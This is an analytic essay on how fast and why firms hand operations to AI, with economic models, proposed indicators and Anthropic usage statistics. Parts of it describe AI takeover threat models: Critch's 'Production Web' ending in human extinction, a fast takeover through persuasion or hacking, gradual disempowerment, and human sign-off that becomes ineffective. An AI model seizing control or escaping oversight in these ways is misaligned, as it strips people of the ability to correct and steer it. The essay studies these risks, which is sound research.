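# Telling fast from slow AI takeover of firm operations: which measurements discriminate

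## Three explanations of why firms hand work to AI

A firm hands its operations over to AI when AI systems take over its work, the checking of that work, and its decisions from people. Economists study this handover because it could affect jobs and wages. AI safety researchers worry that people may struggle to steer a company that can run without them, and that humans could lose control of an economy full of such companies even if no AI system seizes it.

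Guesses about how long a full handover would take range from a few years to several decades, and much of the disagreement is about what sets the pace. Companies might hand over work because their rivals are doing so. They might do it when AI gets reliable enough for the job, and rarely before. Or the pace might depend on people's decisions, such as a chief executive ordering staff to use AI, a developer holding back a model, or a government requiring a human signature.

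### From a tool to a firm without people

Almost every company pays its suppliers in much the same way. A clerk checks each bill against the order and the delivery note, someone with authority approves it, and the bank sends the money.

AI usually enters this routine as a tool. The clerk pastes a confusing invoice into a chatbot and asks why the total doesn't match the order. This is augmentation, in which a person and AI work on a task together, and it can help even when the AI makes many mistakes. The economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) point out in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that a stethoscope improves a doctor's diagnosis without being anywhere near infallible. By contrast, they argue that an automation tool, which does the task itself on instruction, has to perform almost flawlessly almost all the time to be of any use.

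Suppose the company now buys an AI agent, an AI system with tools that let it act, such as running code or sending messages. The agent reads the inbox, matches each bill to its order and prepares the payment, but a clerk must approve the payment before any money moves. This human sign-off is effective only if the clerk would catch a bad payment, and often the clerk wouldn't. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book about AI that writes software, explains that checking properly takes far more effort than clicking "approve", so when the consequences of a miss feel remote, shallow review is rational even for someone who means to be careful. A clerk with three hundred neatly matched invoices to approve is in the same position.

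A company needs much more human review when its reviewers are less reliable. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many cases businesses must send to a person for their agents to meet a reliability target. Lowering the assumed success rate of the human reviewers from 90 to 80 percent, with no change to the agents, raised the average review burden by 23 percentage points. At the lower rate, 311 of the 496 deployment policies sent every case to a person, which amounts to not deploying the agent.

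A firm whose clerks check every invoice the AI processes will eventually question whether they need to. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a way to reduce this checking. Human experts grade the AI's output on a batch of pilot tasks, and their grades set the pass mark for an automatic verifier. After that, output that passes within a set number of attempts is released without human review, and an expert handles the rest. An accounts department that works this way has let the AI run the function, with clerks handling only the invoices that fail.

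How many invoices should go out unseen? *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a problem of minimising cost. Let *a* be the share of the agent's actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of reviewing one action and *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action. Errors also spread (a wrong bank detail spoils every later payment to that supplier), so harm per action grows with *a*, at a rate β. The average cost per action is then

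*c*(1 − *a*) + *h* · *a*(1 + β*a*)

and it is lowest at *a* = (*c* − *h*) / (2β*h*), provided that this value lies between 0 and 1. Say that checking an invoice costs $3, that an unchecked one loses the firm 90 cents on average, and that β is 1.5. The firm should leave 78 percent unchecked. If the expected loss falls to 75 cents, it should check nothing, and at $3 or more it should check everything. The dollar figures are invented, and the formula flatters the clerks by assuming that they catch every error. Still, on these numbers a fourfold fall in the cost of the AI's mistakes is enough to take review from total to nil. If errors did not spread at all, the switch would come at a single point, where *h* drops below *c*.

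An AI agent that pays a firm's bills does not yet run the firm, because people still choose the suppliers, decide how much cash to hold and pick which bills to dispute. In the last step, AI systems make those decisions too, and the payment agent takes its instructions from another agent. In October 2025, Lukic, Kataeva and colleagues wrote in *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals*, an article from the consultancy BCG, that no true AI-only firm existed. They listed obstacles in reasoning, coordination between agents and dealing with the physical world. They also wrote that no jurisdiction recognised an AI as a legal person, so an AI could not sign binding documents. They expected human founders to go on signing for such firms.

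A signature of that kind is weak evidence of who is in charge, because a person could remain a signatory on the bank mandate for years after people stopped reading the invoices. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that boards and other human overseers stay essential only while people remain at least competitive at the tasks involved, including monitoring.

### Rivals, reliability or choice

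On the competitive account, firms hand work to AI because their rivals do and because keeping people involved loses them business. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) illustrates this with a story called the "Production Web". Several software companies sell a management assistant that reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can also direct their staff. Companies that don't automate their decisions this way start to fall behind, so they adopt it too. The most automated firms close deals fastest and come to trade mostly with each other, and within a few years software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of them. The boards still meet but can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them, and the story ends in human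 extinction.

Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of being bypassed. The ending is the same each time. He argues that competitive pressure drives the process regardless of who takes which step, so restraining a single company may achieve very little.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* without using fiction. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage to firms willing to cede control, perhaps to the point of becoming uncompetitive. They also describe other pressures to use AI. A company can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Human labour is subject to minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, which have few equivalents for AI. Once a task looks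 likely to go to AI, firms and workers also stop investing in the skill, so a company that has hired no junior accounts staff for five years will find it hard to go back.

Both works rely on reasoning about what markets would do, not on measurements of whether oversight loses firms business today. They also need the technology to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios that takes Kulveit and colleagues as one of its two main cases, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption such scenarios share. Without that progress, the pressure may end. A rival that replaces eighteen of its twenty clerks with an AI agent has an advantage only if the agent's mistakes cost less than the eighteen salaries, or if the rival wins the customers before the mistakes surface.

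On the capability-threshold account, firms hand over a function once AI does it reliably enough, and rarely before then. The podcaster Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI has spread slowly through firms because the models lack abilities that jobs require. He dismisses as "cope" the common explanation that all technology spreads slowly. A worker makes a hundred small judgements a day that rest on context picked up at work, and AI has no robust way of picking it up. In accounts, for example, matching a bill to an order is easier than knowing that one supplier always bills March deliveries in April, or that "fine" in an email from the warehouse counts as confirmation.

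If AI could learn such things the way a person does, Patel thinks it would spread through firms extremely quickly. It could read a company's files in minutes. Employers can't easily tell good job candidates from bad ones, but a company could copy an AI worker it had already vetted. Patel also borrows an argument from the writer Steven Byrnes: skilled immigrants fit into the economy immediately, so an equally capable AI should too.

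Comparing AI to an immigrant engineer is reasonable but doesn't settle the matter, because the engineer arrives in an economy whose contracts, passwords and liability rules already assume a human employee. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan draws on the theory of how innovations diffuse and expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. The deployment gap is the difference between what AI systems can do in tests and what firms let them do. If diffusion is the bottleneck, this gap can stay wide for years after AI is good enough. But if Patel is right, much of the gap is an illusion, because the tests leave out what the job needs.

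On the deliberate-choice account, managers, AI developers or governments set the pace by deciding whether to hand work to AI or hold it back. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson come closest to stating this account in full. They argue that AI has no fixed direction, and give the example of an airline that wants cheaper and more reliable aircraft maintenance. The airline could buy a system that tells untrained workers which screw to turn, with robots to follow later, or one that helps certified mechanics make better diagnoses. Both systems serve the same goal but have opposite effects on the value of human expertise. They think firms lean towards the automating kind because of skewed incentives, path dependence and an ideology in computer science that prizes machines exceeding all human abilities. They discuss nine policy directions that might change the balance, including changes to the tax code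 and antitrust enforcement.

Their paper supports this account only in part. It is more about which kind of AI gets built than about how soon firms adopt it. Some of the incentives it identifies as causes are market incentives, which would also fit the competitive account. Its remark about near-flawless performance could also fit an explanation based on thresholds.

This overlap is hard to avoid, because a manager who automates under pressure from rivals has still made a decision. The invoice formula helps separate the three explanations. Better AI lowers *h*, the harm from an unreviewed payment. Competition raises the effective value of *c*, because faster rivals gain ground while a bill waits for a clerk. A deliberate choice sets *a* directly, regardless of AI quality or competition. All three can happen at one company in the same year, so the useful question is which changed first and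 by how much.

### Fast and slow

In a fast scenario, most of a firm's operations pass to AI within a few years, while in a slow one this takes decades. Lukic and colleagues say they don't know whether AI-only firms will arrive in "five years or 15". They also report that Microsoft, in April 2025, expected that within five years every organisation would have started to become a "frontier firm", where agents do the work and people oversee them. These forecasts come from a consultancy and a software vendor, which both have a commercial interest in the subject. The forecasts also concern different events, and neither covers the one that matters most, the point at which most operations at ordinary firms have passed to AI.

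Writers on AI takeover also use "fast" and "slow", but for shorter periods. They define a takeover as an outcome in which AI systems with goals that people would reject make the most consequential decisions about the future. A handover does not have to end that way. For example, a firm can hand bill payment to an agent that pays the right bills on time. A takeover is "slow" if people lose control over a period of years, and "fast" if a sudden jump in capability causes it much sooner. The Production Web describes a slow takeover by this standard, although a company that replaced its whole staff in a few years would count as a very fast handover.

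Fast takeover stories typically assume an AI that can seize power from a weak starting position through persuasion, hacking or some new weapon. They require few assumptions about markets, because events move too quickly for anyone to respond. People's behavior is harder to explain in slow stories, where they keep deploying flawed systems for years and patch the faults after each small disaster. The usual explanation is strong competitive pressure. The AI in these stories can be less capable, since firms have already given it control of factories and bank accounts, and in the mildest version it never seizes anything.

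A slow takeover also requires patches that work for a while before failing, because patches that kept working would prevent a catastrophe, and early failures would probably frighten people into stopping.

Historical precedents differ on whether competitive pressure could be that strong. The nuclear powers did not use their weapons in every war where doing so might have given them an edge, but the world kept burning fossil fuels long after the first plausible evidence of climate change. Whether firms hold back depends largely on how soon the damage follows the profit and whether it falls on whoever caused it. An agent that pays a fraudster hurts its own company within weeks, which gives the company a reason to be cautious. The company has much less reason to be cautious about slowly losing the people who know how the accounts work.

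The speed of a handover does not identify its cause. Competition plays a large part in the slow takeover stories, but it can also drive a fast one. In Critch's post, it drives both the Production Web and a "flash economy", in which automated trading organisations appear on the internet, number in the dozens by day 60 and have business arrangements with almost every major company by day 150.

The other explanations are also compatible with either a fast or a slow handover. Patel expects AI that learns like a person "in the next decade or two", followed by very rapid adoption. Someone who shared his reasoning but expected that AI next year would forecast a fast handover. Deliberate choice can also speed up or slow the handover. A chief executive can order the accounts department to run on agents by December, whether or not they are ready. A government can pause deployment or require human review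 by law, and European Union law already provides a right to human oversight of some machine decisions.

The cause of the handover determines what would change its pace. A company that holds back on principle will slow the handover if choice drives it, but if competition drives it, the company may only lose customers to a less scrupulous rival.

### What a useful measurement looks like

Telling these explanations apart, or telling fast takeover from slow, requires a discriminating indicator, which is a measurement whose expected value differs between them. The number of companies using AI somewhere in their accounts departments is a poor one, since it should rise under all three explanations. The share of invoices that agents pay without sign-off is more likely to work if it is compared with the dates when better models came out or when rivals automated.

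Even a well-chosen indicator can mislead through a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in who or what is counted. Suppose ten large firms each let agents pay 20 percent of invoices without review. Ten small firms with simpler bills then sign up with the same software provider, and each lets agents pay 80 percent without review. The provider's average across firms rises from 20 to 50 percent, although no firm has changed its behaviour.

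Data lag is the time between the period a figure describes and its publication. A nine-month lag matters little if the handover takes thirty years, but if it takes three, a quarter of the handover is over before anyone sees the figure.

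## What each explanation predicts

An indicator can discriminate between explanations if a finding is more probable under one than under another. Statisticians call the probability of a finding if an explanation is true the likelihood of that explanation. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's prior probability by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the updated probabilities add up to one.

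In an invented example, an analyst gives the competitive, capability-threshold and deliberate-choice accounts a probability of one third each. A software provider's records then show that unsupervised actions (those AI agents take without human sign-off) rose smoothly over a year in which two better models came out. The analyst thinks a smooth rise is fairly likely under the competitive account, because rivals put pressure on each other all year. A smooth rise is unlikely under the capability-threshold account, because growth should be concentrated after the two releases. Its likelihood under the deliberate-choice account is in between, since managers make their decisions at scattered dates.

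| Account | Before | Likelihood of a smooth rise | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Capability-threshold | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Deliberate-choice | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The provider's customers then report that they employ fewer people than a year ago. The analyst gives this a likelihood of 0.5 under all three accounts, since firms that hand work to AI may cut staff whatever their reason for doing so. Multiplying each probability by 0.5 and dividing by the new total leaves them at 0.50, 0.17 and 0.33. The fall in headcount could still help tell a fast takeover from a slow one, because a fall larger than a slow scenario allows would be evidence of a fast one.

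If a second provider published an equally smooth chart, treating it as independent evidence would raise the probability of the competitive account from 0.50 to 0.64. But if the two providers share most of their customers, the second chart adds little new information, and most of that increase would come from counting the same evidence twice.

The likelihoods are judgements, and the 0.2 is the least reliable because it assumes that a capability threshold produces a visible jump.

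### Can a small improvement cause a jump?

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work*, model production as a sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or let AI do it and check the result. A firm can also let AI do several steps in a row and have a person check only the last result. They call this an AI chain. For example, an accounts department might let AI read a bill, find the order and prepare the payment, and have a clerk check only the payment.

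A chain saves checking, but one failed step spoils the whole run and the worker has to start again. If the AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, and each attempt takes the worker a time *t*, the expected time is

*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

Each *q* equals α^*d*, where α is the general quality of AI, a number between 0 and 1, and *d* is the difficulty of the step.

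One of their worked examples has two steps. A specialist does a short, hard step (difficulty 6) and hands the result to a less skilled worker, who does a long, easy one (difficulty 1). If the units of time are hours, the specialist costs 5 an hour and needs one hour for the work and another for the hand-off. The other worker costs 2 an hour and needs four hours. Without AI, the product costs 5 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 18.

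- While α is below 0.25, people do everything and the cost stays at 18.
- Between 0.25 and about 0.77, the specialist carries on as before and the other worker uses AI for the easy step, at one hour per attempt. The cost is 10 + 2/α.
- Above about 0.77, AI does both steps in a chain and the less skilled worker checks the final result. The cost is 2/α⁷, and the firm no longer needs the specialist.

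So small gains in quality can produce a jump. When α goes from 0.76 to 0.77, the specialist's job disappears and nobody checks the result of the hard step any more, yet the firm's costs fall only from 12.63 to 12.46. They fall by about 1.1 over the next hundredth of α, compared with 0.03 over the hundredth before the switch. The handover would therefore appear late in cost or productivity figures, and only as a change in slope, whereas a record of who did and checked each step would show the jump itself.

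At the switch, the AI gets the hard step right only about one time in five. The chain still saves a little money because the cheaper worker's attempts, about six on average, cost less in total than the specialist's two hours plus the AI-assisted easy step. This holds only if that worker recognises every failure, which is an assumption of the model. With invoices, the firm would send any wrong payment that looked right.

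The switching point can also move without any change in the AI. In the example, doubling the specialist's pay lowers it from 0.77 to about 0.71. A firm whose AI had stayed at 0.73 would then hand the specialist's work over to it. If the pay rose because rivals were poaching specialists, competition would have caused a handover that looked like the AI crossing a capability threshold.

A provider's totals may not show the jumps. A new model raises quality for all the provider's customers on the same day, which gives every firm whose switching point lies between the old and new quality a reason to switch. But the big savings in the example require the firm to redesign jobs, and some firms do that in a month while others take two years. The total can therefore rise smoothly even though each firm jumped. If the analyst in the invented example accepts this and raises the likelihood of a smooth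 rise under the threshold account from 0.2 to 0.4, the final probabilities become 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29, so the smooth rise is only weak evidence for choosing among the explanations. Records for a single function at a single firm would be more informative.

In the model, the order of the steps also matters. Suppose a job has ten steps, five that AI always gets right and five that it nearly always gets wrong, and each step takes five hours by hand and one hour to check. If the two kinds alternate, the job takes 30 hours. If the five that AI gets right come first, they form one chain with a single check, and the job takes 26. Two departments with the same mix of work in a different order should therefore leave different amounts of it unchecked. Demirer and colleagues found that the tasks AI performs in American occupations tend to sit next to each other, although they relied on a GPT model to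 put each occupation's tasks in order. This supports the idea of chains but doesn't test whether firms switch suddenly, which would take data from the same firms over time.

### When checking costs more than doing

In the two-step example, it is always practical for a person to check the end of the chain. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this to stop being true. They describe a cost to automate tasks that falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and a cost to verify the results that falls slowly if at all, because it depends on human time and on experience that takes years to build. The gap between what agents can do and what people can practically check therefore widens.

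They sort work into four zones:

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Matching bills to orders belongs in the top left. An agent that renegotiates hundreds of supplier contracts might belong in the top right, because the harm from a bad clause can take years to appear. Catalini and his co-authors similarly argue that firms first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code because a person can judge the output in seconds.

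They argue that as agents take on longer tasks, the competitive pressure to deploy stays while checking becomes the scarce resource, so a firm can profit from deploying agents that nobody verifies. The firm keeps the gains, and other people bear part of the risk. In the invoice formula, with a checking cost of $3 and an expected loss of 90 cents per unchecked invoice, the firm left 78 percent unchecked. If suppliers and customers bear a third of that loss, through late payments and hours on the phone, the firm counts only 60 cents. Its cheapest policy is then to check nothing, even though the AI has not improved and no rival has changed its behavior.

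This suggests a way to separate the competitive account from the threshold account. If reliability sets the pace, unsupervised actions should grow fastest in functions where the AI's error rate has fallen most. If competition sets it, they should also grow where errors are as common as before but checking is slow and expensive, because firms there gain most on their rivals by skipping the check. A change in liability law could test whether deliberate choice matters. Catalini and colleagues want rules that make firms pay for the wider damage, which would add the missing 30 cents to the firm's calculation. If unsupervised actions fell in the months after such a law, with the same models in use, that would be good evidence that choices can set the pace.

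Companies may use AI to check AI, which the paper warns creates false confidence because the two systems can share blind spots. A log that marks an action as "reviewed" is therefore ambiguous unless it also records who or what reviewed it. The paper also predicts, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that skills will decline. People learn to check by first doing the routine work, so automating entry-level jobs would raise the cost of checking over the years.

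Both papers present theories of how a cost-minimising firm would behave. They show which patterns are possible but not how common those patterns are.

### Four tests

The three accounts predict different results on four tests. The entries on timing and the deployment gap draw partly on the models above. Those on rivals and reversals are deduced from the accounts themselves.

| Test | Competitive account | Capability-threshold account | Deliberate-choice account | What it says about speed alone |
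|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing against model releases | Growth continues between releases and picks up after a rival automates | Growth bunches after releases that make a function reliable, with little in between | Steps follow orders, budgets or new rules, whatever the models are doing | Little from a single step; shrinking intervals between steps point to a fast handover |
| Markets with many and few rivals | Faster handover where rivals are many | Same pace for the same work in both | No fixed link to the number of rivals; differences follow owners, managers and regulators | A wide difference means that an average hides fast and slow markets |
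| Reversals after incidents | Short and partial, because rivals carry on | Limited to the kind of work that failed, until a better model arrives | As broad and as long as the decision-maker wants, even for work the AI did well | Frequent, lasting reversals point to a slow handover |
| Size of the deployment gap | Small, or negative where firms use AI for work it still fails in tests | Small, if the tests include everything the job needs | Wide wherever someone holds back; closes quickly on an order | A wide gap leaves room for a fast handover even if AI stops improving |

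A new model reaches all competitors at once, so a burst of adoption the following month fits both the threshold account and a race in which each firm hurries because it expects the others to. A department that uses the same models but has no competitors, such as the accounts office of a municipal water company, would help separate the two. If it hands invoice processing to AI in the same month as everyone else, competition is probably not the reason for the burst.

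The number of rivals is only a rough measure of competitive pressure. Two airlines on one route can compete harder than fifty dentists in a city. Markets with few firms also tend to have bigger firms. These have their own software teams and can spread the cost of automation over more invoices, so they could automate early regardless of competition. The comparison should be between firms of similar size doing the same work.

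When an agent pays a fraudster, firms learn something about its reliability, so the threshold account predicts that they will cut back their use of agents, including firms that use the same model and lost nothing. The extent and duration of the cutback distinguish the accounts. A board that bans agents from every kind of payment, including the small recurring bills they have always paid correctly, has gone further than reliability required. If a firm restores the agent after three weeks without a fix because its competitors never stopped using theirs, competition seems to be the reason. If a firm can't return the work to people because it has no clerks left, its continued use of agents is very weak evidence of why it first handed the work over.

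The deployment gap is the only one of the four tests where competition predicts a result that a pure threshold account rules out. If firms routinely give AI work that it fails in realistic tests, they are not waiting for it to become reliable. But this inference depends on the tests being realistic. If Patel is right about what tests leave out, the real gap may be smaller than it looks, and a gap that looks small may already be negative.

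### Three paths to 2030

The four tests mainly concern causes. The most detailed predictions about speed come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), by the economics team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The paper models the US economy up to 2030 and describes a modest, a substantial and an extreme path, without assigning them probabilities.

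The model treats jobs as bundles of tasks and counts each performance of a task as one instance, such as reviewing one contract. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work, which employ 62 percent of American workers. How much AI does depends on two inputs, the share of all tasks it affects and the share of instances of those tasks in which people use it. Other inputs set how much more productive AI makes each instance, how often it does the work by itself, how many new human tasks appear and how easily displaced workers can change occupation.

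| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All task instances done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain per instance | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
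| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive jobs since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the model without AI, GDP grows 2 percent a year, workers receive 60 percent of income, and unemployment is 3.8 percent. The modest path is so close to this that ordinary economic statistics could hardly detect it.

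On the substantial path, AI affects 30 percent of tasks and people use it in 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, so workers use it in 12 percent of everything they do. Each use raises productivity by the 57 percent shown in the table, or 0.45 in logarithms. Labour accounts for 60 percent of costs, so productivity across the economy rises by about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or 3 percent. GDP rises by more because firms also add machines and computing power. Cognitive occupations need fewer people, and some of the displaced workers spend months looking for work in other fields.

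Even the extreme path falls slightly short of a fast handover in the average office, which would not quite have passed most of its work to AI by 2030, though some firms would be well past that point. On that path, AI takes part in nearly half of all cognitive work by 2030 and does 90 percent of that share outright, or about 43 percent of all cognitive work. The model also counts only tasks and does not track who makes the decisions, so a company could automate 43 percent of its office work and keep every important decision with people.

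All three paths start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affects 14 percent of tasks and people use it for a tenth of the instances of those tasks. Almost all of the divergence therefore comes after 2027. The share of task instances done with AI should separate the paths early. On the paper's growth curves, it rises from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to about 2 percent on the modest path, 4 percent on the substantial one and 7.5 percent on the extreme one by the start of 2028. The relative differences are large, but detecting them requires measuring the share to within a percentage point. Comparing GDP with its level in a world without AI is much less useful, because nobody can observe that world. GDP growth, unemployment and workers' share of income are observable, but recessions and interest rates affect them too.

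No single labour-market figure identifies the extreme path, because the damage can appear as unemployment or as lower pay. The main version assumes that each year cognitive wages close half of the gap to the market-clearing level. If wages adjusted at once, unemployment among cognitive workers on the extreme path would be only 2.6 percent, but their wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If wages were very rigid, unemployment would reach 24 percent and wages would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI. An analyst who tracked only unemployment could therefore mistake the extreme path with flexible wages for no change.

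The model does little to identify causes. Its two inputs for how much AI does, the share of tasks it affects and the share of instances it is used for, affect the results only through their product. The 12 percent on the substantial path could come from AI that affects 30 percent of tasks and is used for 40 percent of the instances, or from AI that affects 50 percent and is used for 24. Limited capability holds the handover back more in the first case and limited use does in the second, but GDP would be the same in both. The model also treats the split between automation and augmentation as set by the technology, so it can't represent a manager who chooses to keep people in charge, as in the account that Acemoglu and his co-authors give of the airline and its mechanics. Firms in the model don't differ in how quickly they can adopt AI, so it can't compare crowded markets with quiet ones.

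Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that lets readers enter their own assumptions, lists other things the first version leaves out: policy responses, business cycles, financial disruption, possible catastrophic risks and very capable robots. Leaving out policy responses matters most here because, with cognitive unemployment near 18 percent, a government would probably act, and that could change the path.

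Some of the economists who reviewed an early draft questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme path was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Anthropic counts these among the criticisms still open, and says the extreme path would probably require AI that improves itself recursively. The model cannot generate such a feedback loop because it takes the pace of AI as an input. Economists can therefore use it to calculate what a very fast path would do to jobs and growth, but not to judge how likely that path is.

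The team also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected. When it put the typical answers into the model, the results were close to the substantial path. Respondents disagreed even about whether AI saves time. About 30 percent expected it to save none on a task suited to it, and 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half. The public's expectations of AI are weak evidence about what firms will do with it.

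### Indicators from the debate about jobs

Korinek and colleagues think it may become clear within a year or two which path the economy is on. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Tawil (2026) asks what governments should watch in the meantime. He sorts participants in the debate into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. The "patient" expect a gradual change over several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work for people than it removes. He traces their disagreement to how fast they expect AI to improve and spread, and how many new jobs they expect it to create.

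Tawil recommends three groups of indicators, which line up well with the inputs of Anthropic's model.

| What to track | Examples | Closest input in Anthropic's model | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and reliability | Tests on real work tasks, tests of long-range planning, reliability benchmarks, productivity experiments | Tasks that AI affects; gain per instance | Threshold account from the other two, if compared with adoption |
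| Adoption by first movers | Company spending on AI, use by workflow and type of customer, junior hiring, financial markets | Instances done with AI | Fast from slow |
| Augmentation or substitution | Wages and output in affected jobs, time use, skills in job adverts | AI use that is automation; new human tasks | Job losses from job creation |

The reliability benchmarks deserve more attention than they usually get, because reliability determines how much checking a firm needs. Tawil notes that even if a model works 99 percent of the time, people may still have to check all of its output. Raising accuracy from 95 to 99 percent might therefore change little about who does the work, while a further gain that let the firm stop checking could change it abruptly, much as in the two-step example. A steadily rising capability score would not show in advance which gain would have the larger effect.

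Tawil describes the early adopters as a signal because they use AI before other firms do. That is reasonable for judging speed, but early adopters are unusual firms. A start-up with no old software and no clerks to retrain can hand over its accounts in a week, which is little evidence of how fast a hospital could do so. He also criticises the main American government survey for asking firms only a yes-or-no question about whether they use AI. A firm where one clerk pastes invoices into a chatbot gives the same answer as a firm where agents pay every bill. He wants the Department of Labor to work with AI developers and payroll companies to obtain more detailed records, including records of business use of AI through developers' programming interfaces.

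Slow adoption at first would not settle the argument between his camps. He points out that the patient could be right for some years, until a research breakthrough removes the main obstacles and the fears of the alarmed quickly come true. Korinek and his co-authors similarly note that today's muted labour-market effects fit both a modest path and the early part of an extreme one. A quiet start is about equally likely on either path, so even several quiet years should shift the probabilities only a little, unless they run past the date at which the fast path should have become visible.

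Tawil's list of indicators is weakest on causes. He gives a brief version of the competitive account, writing that lean companies built around AI could take market share from established ones and speed up job cuts elsewhere. But his indicators do not compare markets with many rivals to markets with few, or record when managers or regulators ordered a change. Both would be fairly easy to add to the records he proposes. A payroll company already knows each client's industry, and a survey that asks whether a firm uses AI could also ask who decided on it, when, and what prompted the decision.

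## Usage records: automation against augmentation

Companies that sell access to AI models can see how customers use them. Anthropic has published summaries of its usage records since February 2025 in a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index. The reports sort samples of conversations with Claude by task and by how the user works with Claude. Their best-known figure is the automation share, the percentage of conversations in which Claude does a task on instruction instead of working on it with the user.

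If firms are handing work to AI, the automation share should rise. In chat, it rose from 41 percent in January 2025 to 44 percent in February 2026. But Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that most Claude use a year earlier had been conversations, and that sessions now increasingly consisted of long tasks for agents. So either firms are handing over work slowly, or the chat share misses much of the work they hand over.

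### From a conversation to a percentage

For each report from September 2025 to March 2026, Anthropic drew about a million chat conversations and about a million records from its API, the interface companies use to build Claude into their own software. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the chat sample consumer data, because it comes from Free, Pro and Max accounts, and the API sample enterprise data. Anthropic has Claude, rather than people, read the conversations and answer a fixed set of questions about each one, then publishes the totals.

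One question asks which of five interaction types fits best. The examples in this table are invented.

| Interaction type | Group | What a clerk with a disputed invoice might do |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Ask for a letter to the supplier and take what Claude writes |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Ask for the letter, then ask for a firmer tone |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Work through several drafts with Claude, rewriting parts of each |
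| Learning | Augmentation | Ask what a credit note is |
| Validation | Augmentation | Write the letter and ask Claude to look for mistakes |

Suppose a clerk pastes in a supplier's email and asks for a reply saying that the supplier has billed the firm twice. Claude writes it, the clerk asks for a firmer tone, Claude revises it, and the clerk leaves. The conversation would then pass through these steps:

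1. A random draw picks it from the week's chats, leaving out any that Anthropic's systems have flagged for possible abuse.
2. Claude matches it to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation does. The closest is composing letters in reply to correspondence about matters such as incorrect billing.
3. Claude chooses the interaction type. The first request alone would be directive, but the request for a firmer tone makes it a feedback loop.
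4. A feedback loop belongs to the automation group, so the conversation adds one to the automation count.
5. Claude answers separate questions about purpose, success and autonomy. This was work, it succeeded, and Claude had little to decide because the clerk dictated the content.

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) began the index. For example, the index's public dataset lists 4,704 chats from the United Arab Emirates for one week in February 2026. Of these, 1,533 were directive, 438 feedback loops, 1,487 task iterations, 904 learning and 197 validation, while 145 fitted no type. The automation share combines directive chats and feedback loops, so it is (1,533 + 438) / 4,704, or 41.9 percent.

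That result depends heavily on the fine distinction between a feedback loop and a task iteration. If Claude had labelled one in ten of those task iterations as feedback loops, the share would have been 45 percent. That difference is about as large as the whole rise in chat since January 2025.

The share also gives every conversation the same weight, whether Claude translated a sentence or built a website. It doesn't capture what happens after the conversation, which counts as automation whether the clerk reads the letter twice before sending it or sends it unread. A high share would therefore show that people let Claude do tasks outright, but not that they had stopped checking the results.

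### Does the share trend?

| Published | Period sampled | Chat: automation | Chat: augmentation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 – January 2025 | 41% (first published as 43%) | 56% (57%) | Not covered |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | 49% (45% with an older classifier) | 47% | 77% |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | 45% | 52% | About 75% |
| March 2026 | February 2026 | 44% | 53% | Sharply lower |
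| June 2026 | Spring 2026 | Main text reports autonomy scores instead | – | – |

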